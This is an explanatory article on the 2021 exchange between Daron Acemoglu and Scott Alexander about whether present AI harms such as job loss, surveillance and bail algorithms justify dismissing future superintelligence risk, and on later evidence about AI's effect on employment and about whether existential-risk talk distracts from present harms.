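# Scott Alexander's "Contra Acemoglu": present AI harms and future AI risk

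## What Acemoglu argued and how Alexander replied

In late July 2021, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The post replied to *The AI we should fear is already here* (2021), an opinion piece about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Washington Post had run days earlier. Its author, Daron Acemoglu, is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-author of *Why Nations Fail*. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. Acemoglu told readers to fear what AI systems already do and to stop worrying about superintelligence. Alexander replied that present harm is no evidence against future harm, and that people who work on one should be allies of people who work on the other. As his title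 suggests, he thought the dispute was an old one, and he wrote that the psychologist Steven Pinker and the fiction writer Ted Chiang had made the same argument before.

Acemoglu and Alexander both use their terms loosely, so this section defines them. Present harms are the damage that critics attribute to AI systems already in use, such as lost jobs or biased court decisions. Future risk is the possibility that much more capable AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 government summit, defines three types of AI system. Narrow AI does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that equals or beats people on all or almost all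 cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI falls between the two and can do many different kinds of task. This middle category is missing from both Acemoglu's and Alexander's 2021 texts.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, a higher level of ability than AGI requires. Acemoglu combines the two by describing AGI as the moment when machines perform "at human or superhuman levels in most activities". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. People who study future risk worry most about a superintelligent system with a misaligned aim.

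The two concerns are logically compatible if both can be true at once, practically compatible if society can give attention and money to both, and technically compatible if the same research serves both. Alexander defends all three kinds of compatibility at some point, but the mistake he calls the op-ed's main flaw concerns only logical compatibility.

### The op-ed

Acemoglu opens his article, which is under a thousand words, by saying that alarm about AI tends to focus too much on a distant future. He names four people who have raised it: the entrepreneurs Bill Gates and Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He writes that people should indeed be afraid, "not of what AI might become, but of what it ...". Almost all progress, he says, has been on narrow tasks and involves nothing close to "true reasoning", but the effects can still be pernicious.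 He spends most of the rest of the article listing those effects.

About half of Acemoglu's article is about jobs. He writes that American wages grew fast from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1970s, for workers with and without much education. From the 1980s, median wages stagnated and the real earnings of men without a college degree fell sharply. He blames automation and offshoring for that decline and says that AI is now speeding it up, citing among other things a study of hiring that he wrote with three colleagues.

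Acemoglu answers economists who think automation largely makes up for the jobs it removes. They argue that AI makes firms more productive, the gains raise demand for labour in the same firm or elsewhere in the economy, and displaced workers find new work. Acemoglu accepts the mechanism but disputes its size. Suppose a machine does for 95 dollars what a clerk did for 100. The clerk loses 100 dollars in wages, and the firm gains 5 that might go towards hiring somebody else. The offset would be large only if the machine were far better or far cheaper than the clerk, and Acemoglu says the AI of 2021 was not even very good at recognising faces, understanding language or solving problems. He calls the result a "double whammy" because the technology takes the job without generating the growth that would create another. He takes AI's mediocrity as a premise and argues that a system can do a good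 deal of damage precisely because it is only just good enough to replace workers.

Acemoglu covers the other harms more briefly. Employers use AI to watch workers in warehouses, fast-food restaurants and delivery firms, which shifts power from labour to capital. Governments use it to watch citizens, and his example is the surveillance state that Uyghurs live under in China. American courts use algorithms in bail decisions and increasingly in sentencing, and he says the evidence suggests that the algorithms inherit existing biases and sometimes make them worse. Algorithms also spread misinformation on social media. Acemoglu thinks the damage to democracy is more fundamental than misinformation, because companies and governments can increasingly monitor and manipulate the behaviour of millions of people.

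Acemoglu connects the items on this list with an argument about choice. Every new technology forces decisions about who gains and who loses, he writes, and AI does so more than most because its direction is still open. Companies can use it to replace and monitor people, or to make them better at their work and give them new things to do. He argues that AI's loudest enthusiasts would tend to make that choice in their own favour, so society and government need to oversee it. He put the point more carefully in *Harms of AI*, a working paper from the same year (2021). There he argues that the harms come from how AI is being developed and used, to strengthen corporations and governments against workers and citizens, and are not inherent in the technology. He adds that more competition between firms may not be enough to fix them.

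Acemoglu's argument for oversight is serious and doesn't depend on superintelligence. It would stand without his second paragraph and last few words. But he ends by saying that the best way to reverse the trend is to recognise the harm AI is doing now "and stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander responds mostly to those last words.

### The "main flaw"

Alexander boils the op-ed down to four lines, which in paraphrase run:

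1. There are people who warn that AI could one day become dangerous.
2. Yet AI already does harm today.
3. Therefore it cannot be dangerous in the future.
4. QED.

Alexander then applies the same reasoning to other subjects. In one example, a writer notes that climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, and concludes that nobody need worry about famine and global instability by 2100. In another, an economist hears warnings of a coming collapse and tells everyone to stop worrying about it because the Dow fell half a percent yesterday. Alexander remembers Acemoglu's papers as careful and full of sober statistics, and he can't see why the standard should drop when the subject is AI.

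Alexander's objection is plainly right as a matter of logic. Whether AI systems in use today do harm doesn't settle whether much more capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Using the present harm to deny the future risk requires a further premise, something like "whatever does harm now will not do much greater harm later". Hardly anyone would accept that as a general rule, and the two parallels are meant to show why.

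A weaker version might seem more promising, in which N merely makes F less likely. By the ordinary rules of probability, N lowers the probability of F only if

P(N | F) < P(N | not F),

that is, only if lost jobs and biased bail scores are less to be expected in a world where advanced AI could be catastrophic than in a world where it could not. It is hard to think of a reason why they would be. Someone might suggest that early harms will frighten governments into rules which also head off the later disaster. That is possible, but it is a reason to expect good results from worrying, and Acemoglu doesn't offer it.

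Alexander also objects to what Acemoglu does with Gates, Musk, Hawking and Russell: he "name-drops all these people - then ignores them". Alexander asks why the alarm of such people does not earn the subject at least five minutes' study before a writer dismisses it. There is something in this, though less than he makes of it. He opens his own post by mocking the "luminary in unrelated field" who pronounces on AI risk, and a physicist such as Hawking is open to the same charge. Russell is the one on the list who does AI research for a living. His alarm doesn't show that he is right, but it is a good reason to find out what his argument is before telling a newspaper's readers to forget about it, and Acemoglu says nothing about what the argument is. (By 2026 both Acemoglu and Russell were senior advisers to the safety report that Bengio and colleagues wrote.)

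Elsewhere in the post, Alexander calls Acemoglu's call for oversight reasonable, to the point of being "almost platitudinous". He points out that electricity also powers the Chinese surveillance state, and that it too put people out of work and carried propaganda. He adds that the sixteenth-century Catholic Church would have been glad to oversee the printing press. He also asks how government oversight could restrain a surveillance state when the government is doing the surveillance. That is a good question, but it applies to only one of the harms Acemoglu lists. An American legislature could regulate bail algorithms or the monitoring of warehouse staff. The comparison with electricity shows that AI's harms have precedents, which Acemoglu could accept, since he himself said that every new technology creates such challenges.

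### Whether the reconstruction is fair

Alexander himself seems to doubt that Acemoglu reasoned in those four lines. Near the end of the post, he calls Acemoglu a smart person who is unlikely to have left out an argument by accident. He guesses that Acemoglu did not care about superintelligence at all and used it as a "cute framing device" to win a few more readers for a piece about something else. MIT News's short notice of the op-ed offers slight support for this guess, since it described a case for overseeing how people apply AI and did not mention superintelligence. If the guess is correct, Acemoglu never made the argument in the four lines. He argued for oversight and added a dismissal of superintelligence without defending it. That is careless, and it may do harm in a national newspaper, but it is not a fallacy.

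So it is worth asking what else the closing advice could rest on. The text will bear three readings.

Alexander reads Acemoglu as arguing that present harm rules out future harm. The op-ed's structure gives this reading some support. It opens with people who worry about future AI, then describes present harms, and dismisses the worry at the end without having discussed superintelligence. The main reason a reader will find for the dismissal is the present harms. But Acemoglu never writes that future AI can't be dangerous. Alexander added that claim himself, in the third line of his summary, and it is what makes the argument absurd.

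Another possibility is that AGI is too remote to matter. Here Alexander's summary really is incomplete. He says that the op-ed contains not a single argument besides "AI does bad things now", yet a few paragraphs earlier he has quoted Acemoglu's statement that AI has nothing close to true reasoning. Nor is that a stray remark. Acemoglu opens by complaining of attention to a "distant point in the future", he calls AGI "imagined", and in the passage on jobs he says that current technology is far from general intelligence. Put together, this makes an argument:

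1. A superintelligence would need general intelligence, true reasoning included.
2. Nearly all progress so far is on narrow tasks and comes nowhere near true reasoning.
3. So superintelligence is a long way off.
4. Dangers a long way off do not deserve worry now.
5. So people should stop worrying about superintelligence.

Unlike the four-line version, this version of the argument isn't missing a step. It also avoids Alexander's climate parallel, at least in part. Hurricanes today and famine in 2100 would come from the same warming, so the hurricanes are a stage on the way to the famine. Acemoglu denies that AI harms are connected in this way, because he says progress on narrow tasks has little to do with AGI. If he is right, biased bail scores are not an early stage of superintelligence.

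Acemoglu supports none of the steps. The second describes where the field stood in 2021, and the third is about how fast it will move. To get from the second to the third, he needs a forecast, or an explanation of what is missing and why it will be hard to supply, and the op-ed has neither. The fourth step is weaker still, because whether a distant danger deserves attention now depends on how long it takes to prepare. If it takes thirty years to learn how to control a superintelligence, and one arrives in thirty years, the work has to start now. Acemoglu reasons the same way about the dangers he does care about. *Harms of AI* recommends understanding AI's social costs early, before they are fully realised and become difficult or impossible to reverse.

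The premise about reasoning has not held up, and Acemoglu no longer defends it. In Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), he says that anyone who still thinks AI is a "stochastic parrot", a machine that produces plausible text without understanding, must have their "head in the sand", and he praises how AI now does mathematical proofs. He still treats AGI as a future development. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that truly huge productivity gains would need "something close to AGI".

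The last reading is that Acemoglu doesn't dispute the possibility of future risk and is only saying that present harms should come first. Some of his wording fits this. He says that alarm focuses "too much" on the future, which is a complaint about proportion, and he presents dropping the subject as the "best way" to reverse a trend, which makes it a means to an end. Several of Alexander's readers defended the op-ed this way. In a follow-up the next day, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021), Alexander allowed that the argument "potentially makes sense", provided that worrying about one thing really does reduce worry about the other.

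Even if that is granted, the priority reading supports only "worry less", but Acemoglu wrote "stop". It also requires comparing the size of present harms and future risk, which he doesn't attempt. If, for illustration, AI had a one in a hundred chance of wiping out all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be eighty million deaths, and very few present harms could outrank that. Many people distrust such arithmetic when the probabilities are guesses. But anyone who ranks present harms far above future risk must think catastrophe is very unlikely, or so far off that work on it can wait, which is the remoteness argument again.

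Acemoglu probably held both views, that superintelligence is remote and that present harms should take priority, but he compressed them so much in the op-ed that neither was clear. The op-ed does give some reason to stop worrying about superintelligence, contrary to Alexander's claim, but he was right that it gives no adequate one. The argument for priority also depends on the present harms being real. As Alexander pointed out, a writer who sets aside one danger as speculative should be able to show that the harms he prefers to discuss exist.

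## Whether the harms Acemoglu named were already visible

In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander's second objection is that a writer who puts visible harms first should do "an exceptionally good job" of establishing the present problems, and he isn't sure that Acemoglu did. If the job losses in the op-ed are also a forecast, readers are choosing between two forecasts and have no reason to prefer Acemoglu's on the grounds that its harms are already visible.

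Alexander knows that these doubts conflict with the rest of his post, where he asks the two camps to be allies, and he admits to hypocrisy in the passage's heading. He calls the doubts his "personal bad opinions only" and stresses that he does not represent the people who work on long-term risk. He says they are extremely concerned about narrow AI in the present and keep offering alliances to those who study it.

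Alexander also doesn't dispute every harm the op-ed names. He accepts that the surveillance of Uyghurs is real and extremely bad. He does dispute the claim about jobs, which Acemoglu called the "most ominous" effect of existing AI. The post gives no argument about algorithmic bias or damage to democracy, and refers readers to the fourth section of his review of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on controlling advanced AI. Bias in the courts would need different evidence from job loss anyway, because a skewed score that keeps a defendant in jail is a harm even if no national statistic changes.

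### The hiring study

Alexander followed the op-ed's links, and the closest thing to support he found was a hiring study by Acemoglu and three other economists. Acemoglu writes in the op-ed that the study found that firms that adopt 1 percent more AI cut their hiring by about 1 percent.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues used a database of nearly all the job vacancies that American employers posted online from 2010 to 2018, which the company Burning Glass had collected from about 40,000 websites. They grouped the vacancies by establishment, meaning one firm's postings in one local labour market, and left out the sectors that mainly sell AI.

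They had no direct record of which establishments used AI, so they estimated how exposed each one was to it. They took the mix of occupations an establishment advertised in 2010–12, gave each occupation a score for how much of its work AI could do, and averaged the scores. They did this three times, each time with scores from a different outside research team. Felten, Raj and Seamans had asked online workers how relevant recent advances in AI, such as image recognition, were to the abilities each job requires. Webb had compared job descriptions with the text of AI patents. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock had rated tasks for their suitability for machine learning, including tasks that AI could not yet do.

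The economists then asked whether the more exposed establishments had changed their hiring by 2016–18. The table gives the approximate difference associated with one standard deviation more exposure. On the Felten measure, one standard deviation is about the gap in exposure between finance and mining.

| Source of the exposure scores | AI vacancies | Other vacancies | Other vacancies, comparing establishments of the same firm |
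|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | +16% | −14% | −5% |
| Webb | +7% | −17% | −2% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | +4% | +7% | +1% |

On the Felten scores, a 16 percent rise in AI vacancies goes with a 14 percent fall in other vacancies, which is presumably where the op-ed's "1 percent for 1 percent" comes from. The decline on those scores holds under every set of controls the economists tried. On the Webb scores it holds under most of them, and on the third set of scores there is no decline. Acemoglu and colleagues put less weight on the third set because it measures what AI might do in the future and predicts AI hiring poorly. That is a fair reason, but the result still depends on how one measures exposure.

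The op-ed's claim is also stronger than the regression behind it. The claim is about firms that adopt AI, whereas the study compares establishments whose work is suitable for AI. A 2020 study by Babina and colleagues, which the paper cites, looked at observed AI investment and found that the firms making it grew more than the others. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that the difference in method may explain the difference in results.

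Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2020) then looked for the same pattern in whole occupations and industries. They found no detectable loss of employment or wages in the more exposed ones. Alexander quotes this result from the abstract of their working paper, *AI and Jobs*, which says that AI is "not yet having detectable aggregate labor market consequences".

So Acemoglu and Alexander could both cite the paper accurately, because they were citing different results from it. The results are compatible because a comparison between establishments shows only that the exposed ones hired less than the others, and the people they didn't hire may have found work elsewhere. The published paper says that its estimate "does not imply an aggregate reduction in total hiring". It attributes the lack of a detectable aggregate effect to AI still being too small relative to the American labour market.

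Alexander adds that the economist Robin Hanson and his co-author Keller Scholl tried the same analysis and got the same result. He says the literature had made him more sceptical of a current AI unemployment problem than he was a few years earlier, and concludes that there is either no sign of one or "only the weakest trace of a signal". That understates a 14 percent difference in a sample of about a million establishments, but it is more accurate than the op-ed's talk of tangible costs, if those mean unemployment across the economy.

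### Displacement without much growth

The study does offer some support for the mechanism in the op-ed, in which AI is just good enough to replace workers and not good enough to create much growth. Acemoglu and colleagues set it out in a model of a single establishment. When AI can newly do some of the establishment's tasks, the proportional change in its other employment is roughly

[−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure.

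Exposure is the share of the work that AI can now do profitably, and the −1 represents the workers it displaces from that work. The rest of the bracket is the gain that offsets this loss. AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by a proportion π, the establishment passes on a share ρ of the saving to customers through lower prices, and ε measures how strongly customers respond.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do a tenth of the work and cuts the cost of that work by 5 percent, that all of the saving reaches customers, and that ε is 3. The bracket is then −1 + 2 × 0.05, or −0.9, so the establishment loses 9 percent of its jobs. Employment would stay level only if AI cut the cost of that work by half. In the model, then, mediocre AI is worse for workers than excellent AI, as the op-ed said.

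The economists read the fall in hiring as a sign that the AI of the 2010s mostly replaced people and brought only modest productivity gains. This is an inference, since they did not track productivity. They concede in a footnote that the gains might have been larger but had little effect on demand, for instance because firms kept the savings.

Acemoglu's better evidence concerns the industrial robots of the 1990s and 2000s. He describes his work on them with Pascual Restrepo, also a co-author of the hiring study, in an interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026). Wages fell for people who did tasks the robots took over, such as welding and painting. If AI is the same kind of automation, it is reasonable to expect similar harm. But that is a forecast, and in 2021 Acemoglu presented the harm as already under way.

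### The evidence by 2026

The best-known evidence since then is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

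The 19 percent is a gap between two groups and does not mean that one in five young people in these jobs was laid off. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that employment in the affected group was shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, according to a dashboard that Brynjolfsson runs with the payroll company ADP.

Researchers still dispute whether AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) answered an earlier version of the paper, in which the gap was 16 percent. They agree that young workers in these fields are struggling but call the diagnosis flawed. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. Other explanations are possible, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and interest rates rose steeply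 in both countries that year. But one would expect the effect of a shock in 2022 to fade, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has widened steadily since they first documented it in August 2025.

The measurement problem in the hiring study also remains. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, analyzed five ways to measure a job's exposure to AI. Their results differ most for the jobs that people most often call endangered, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

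French evidence is also inconclusive. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) calls the net effect uncertain. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

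The evidence that AI is harming one group of workers is much stronger now than it was in 2021, because it comes from payrolls instead of job advertisements and the gap has kept growing. But it can't show that the harms named in the op-ed were already visible, because it concerns generative AI, which employers had barely begun to use when Acemoglu wrote. Job losses are still not visible in the economy as a whole.

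### What each man expected

In the same passage, Alexander writes that AI probably will cause unemployment or underemployment "sometime soon", and that he supports discussing policies such as a universal basic income to prepare for it. He gave no date or number, so nobody can strictly score the prediction. Five years later, the gap among young workers comes closest to fulfilling it.

Acemoglu, who had called job loss the most ominous effect of existing AI, became known for low estimates of it. He explains the best known of them in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. Two years earlier he had predicted that by the end of the decade AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the work in the American economy. Because earlier technologies had spread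 slowly, he expected firms to automate only about a quarter of those tasks within ten years, or about 5 percent of all work. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the matching estimate for productivity, a total gain of about 0.55 percent over the decade.

He expects change to be slow mainly because he thinks a good model is not yet a useful product. His example is speech recognition, which he has depended on since 1997, when repetitive strain injuries in both arms stopped him typing. The program he bought that year, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, was already close to 95 percent accurate. The company then changed hands several times, and its later owners turned to medical and business customers. He says the software on his computer today is only slightly better than it was in 2000.

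One case can't show that AI will go the same way. Acemoglu grants that the models have improved faster than he expected, but he told Conversations with Tyler on 15 July 2026 that applications had been slower to appear, and that he would revise his estimates up a little, "but not radically". Even 5 percent of the work done by an American workforce of roughly 160 million is the work of eight million people, though it would be spread over many more jobs than that.

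Two days before that interview, Acemoglu signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement that sounds far more alarmed. It warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, with risks including large-scale job displacement. Brynjolfsson was one of its four organisers, and the more than 200 economists and AI researchers who initially signed it included 16 Nobel laureates, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

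Signing the statement did not strictly contradict the 5 percent estimate. The statement describes only what may happen, and a person can want to prepare for an outcome they think unlikely. The economist John Cochrane, quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, attacked the statement because he took it to mean that since AI might have big effects, policymakers must act before they know what they are doing. In a post on X that Axios also quotes, Acemoglu gave a different reason for signing. He said that the industry's focus on AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that somebody has to redirect it. Lichtenberg adds that recent advances had made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption.

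In October 2026 Acemoglu went further in an interview with the German magazine Der Spiegel. The Russian state broadcaster RT (2026) quotes him as saying that if we come anywhere near the superintelligence that the big technology companies want to build, the labour market will cease to exist, with room left only for artisans, specialised engineers and entrepreneurs. Because this statement is conditional, he can believe it and still expect AI to take over only 5 percent of work, provided he thinks superintelligence is not close. RT opens its report with an unconditional version, saying that he expects AI, as companies are now developing it, to destroy the labour market within ten years. That would be a complete reversal since July.

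In 2021 Acemoglu told readers to stop worrying about superintelligence and pay attention to what AI was doing to jobs, but by late 2026 he considered superintelligence the worst threat to jobs that he could foresee.

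## Whether worry about future AI takes attention from present harms

Acemoglu's advice to stop worrying about superintelligence would help workers only if the worry was harming them. The distraction argument is that talk of future risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms. Acemoglu assumed this in 2021. He and others have since argued for it, and two political scientists have tested part of it experimentally.

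### How the distraction is supposed to work

The simplest version of the argument is that attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, a legislature passes only so many laws a year, and most people have other things to think about than AI. Dramatic claims tend to get more of that attention. Lichtenberg quotes Acemoglu complaining in August 2026 of a "tendency to escalate everything, because that gets attention", in both politics and AI. Human extinction is about as extreme as a claim can get, and a present harm such as a skewed bail score looks dull by comparison.

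In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, a Project Syndicate column reprinted in the Oman Observer, Acemoglu (2024) blamed the fixation on superintelligence partly on hype that serves the technology industry. He argued that the more people discuss what a superintelligent AI might do, the more they believe that AGI is imminent, which attracts heavy investment and gives executives "another free pass".

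Most of the column is about who controls AI. Acemoglu supposes that AGI will arrive in, say, 2040, and considers the year before, when AI is extremely capable but still does what people tell it, and a firm he calls Corporation X owns it. Corporation X could destroy democracy deliberately, or might do so by accident while enriching its shareholders. Solving misalignment wouldn't help, since the AI would be doing what its owner wanted. This is a good reason to think that alignment research isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the research is unnecessary. A scenario set in 2039 also fits poorly with the column's closing recommendation to pay attention to "more immediate risks".

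Critics of the industry have developed the argument further. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that warnings about human extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful and so encourage people to adopt them. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that a company risks no money by worrying about superintelligence, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

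Loi, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future dangers could in theory inform each other. They say this "breaks down" once people rank dangers by multiplying even a small chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, because no present harm can outweigh the result. This is a fair objection to that way of setting priorities, but it doesn't apply to the many people who fear AI without counting future generations.

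In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) restated the argument after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But that opposition grew during three years of prominent warnings about extinction, which counts against the distraction argument. Lennard also mentions that AI shares fell during the latest warnings, whereas Acemoglu's account implies that they should rise. A few days of trading are weak evidence either way, and investors may well like talk of imminent AGI and dislike talk of slowing down.

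### Alexander's test cases

Alexander addressed the distraction argument the day after his first post, in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, by applying the same wording to other subjects. He thinks it sounds absurd to tell people to worry about police faking evidence *instead of* police brutality, because anyone who learns that the police do one is more likely to believe that they do the other. He finds it absurd, too, to tell people to worry about new COVID variants instead of Republican obstruction in Congress, but in this case because the subjects are too unrelated to compete.

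Alexander's closest analogies to AI compare a large, speculative danger with a smaller, present one. One compares nuclear war with the civil war then going on in Ethiopia, and the other compares pandemic preparedness with helping people already dying of diseases such as pneumonia. He says nobody would argue in these cases either that worrying about the first takes attention from the second.

Alexander then borrows two terms from economics. Two concerns are complements if more of one leads to more of the other, and substitutes if it leads to less. He thinks the two kinds of police abuse are probably complements, and that Congress and COVID are neither. Acemoglu's argument requires present and future AI dangers to be substitutes, and Alexander jokes that they would be the only such pair "in the entire intellectual universe".

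The joke doesn't prove much, because an argument can be rare and still be right. Alexander himself suggests that supporters of different causes may have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other in public. If they do, the causes could be taking money from each other all the time without anybody saying so.

Breiman, Nasidi and colleagues (2007), who worked for the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Nigerian health ministry, made the argument about pandemics that Alexander said nobody would make. In *Preparedness for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Pandemic in Africa*, they wrote that "frenetic global activity" over bird flu was diverting money, staff and focus from diseases that were already killing people, such as childhood pneumonia. Nigeria had confirmed one human case of bird flu, and health ministry staff across Africa had spent months on pandemic planning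 while critical programmes stood still.

Breiman and his colleagues still thought pandemics were worth worrying about, but they wanted countries to spend the new money on surveillance that would detect measles and cholera as well as influenza. In an overstretched ministry, work on pandemics took attention from present diseases, but better-designed spending could have made each effort help the other. If that is typical, whether present and future AI dangers compete for attention may depend more on the institutions handling them than on the dangers themselves.

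People in global health still make this complaint. *The devil's in the detail*, an appraisal of newer ways to finance pandemic preparedness, warns that they may divert money from diseases that cause more illness. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* describes a similar complaint about HIV funding. Roger England argued in the British Medical Journal that donors were giving HIV far more than its share of the world's disease justified.

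Such complaints can be mistaken, even when they come from national officials. *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations* reports that many officials in the African countries it covers thought HIV money was crowding out other health priorities, but spending figures did not confirm this. Resentment was strongest in Burkina Faso, Ghana and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which spent the least on HIV relative to total health spending. For American aid, *‘Show me the money’* finds that HIV money may well have added to other health aid rather than replaced it, since total health aid rose along with it. But the shares for health systems and reproductive health fell, and the analysis can't establish whether HIV funding was the reason.

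### Where the money would go

Alexander thinks the distraction argument makes more sense for money than for attention, because some funders do have a fixed budget for one subject. He recalls an article urging that money for research into curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. A disability charity could make that switch, but in his view there was no "generic Center For AI" that could move its budget from superintelligence to algorithmic bias. The money for long-term AI research came from groups like the Long-Term Future Fund and from rich individuals like Elon Musk. If the fund gave up on AI, it would probably turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and Musk would spend his money on something else that interested him.

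An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose donors give 100 million dollars a year to research on future AI risk, and an op-ed persuades them to stop. They move 98 million to pandemics and nuclear war and 2 million to present AI harms. Suppose also that the future-risk work had been attracting 3 million a year to present harms, because it got other funders interested in AI or because some of the research served both purposes. Groups that work on present harms would then end up a million dollars worse off. In general, they gain from the withdrawal only if

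s > c,

where s is the share of each withdrawn dollar that goes to present harms, and c is the present-harm funding that the same dollar used to attract. Here s is 0.02 and c is 0.03.

If a government office with a fixed AI budget funded the research instead, it might move half the money to work on present harms. With s at 0.5 and c unchanged, that work would gain $47 million.

Alexander's answer was reasonable for the donors he named in 2021, but the list of funders has grown. Loi and colleagues name some newer sources, such as OpenAI, which has offered grants for research on aligning superhuman AI since 2023, and Britain's Alignment Project, which gets money from governments and companies as well as philanthropists. A government could move such money to work on bias or surveillance more easily than the Long-Term Future Fund could, so the distraction argument is stronger for public and corporate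 budgets than for the private donations Alexander had in mind.

### The premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the distraction argument out in full, drawing on articles and interviews by critics. In paraphrase:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation;
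   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - politicians aim legislation at AI that may exist one day.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and his colleagues find its premises largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose sharply, to 25.2 billion dollars in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in theirs too, and they usually played risks down. Companies also don't always steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive, for example, publicly called biased output from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

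The best evidence offered against the idea that worry about future AI takes attention from present harms comes from government policy. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models but signed several on present problems such as deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement.

They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum, but they concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, a developer worried about toxic output might put effort into cleaning its training data, which might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

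Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the analysis, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a possible source of bias, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong. A bigger limitation is that much of the analysis shows only that critics have not proved their case. Biden's order addressed present harms, but we can't tell from it whether policy would have done more about them if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

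An earlier check by Grunewald (2023), which Swoboda and colleagues rely on, has the same difficulty. Grunewald found that searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while existential risk was in the news, and that AI ethics organisations were still getting funding. This is evidence against drastic crowding out. But ChatGPT had raised interest in AI in general, which could have hidden a modest effect.

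### What alarming headlines do to readers

An experiment avoids this problem because researchers decide at random who sees the warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

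Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how the headlines changed the ratings of immediate harms, with p-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

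| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

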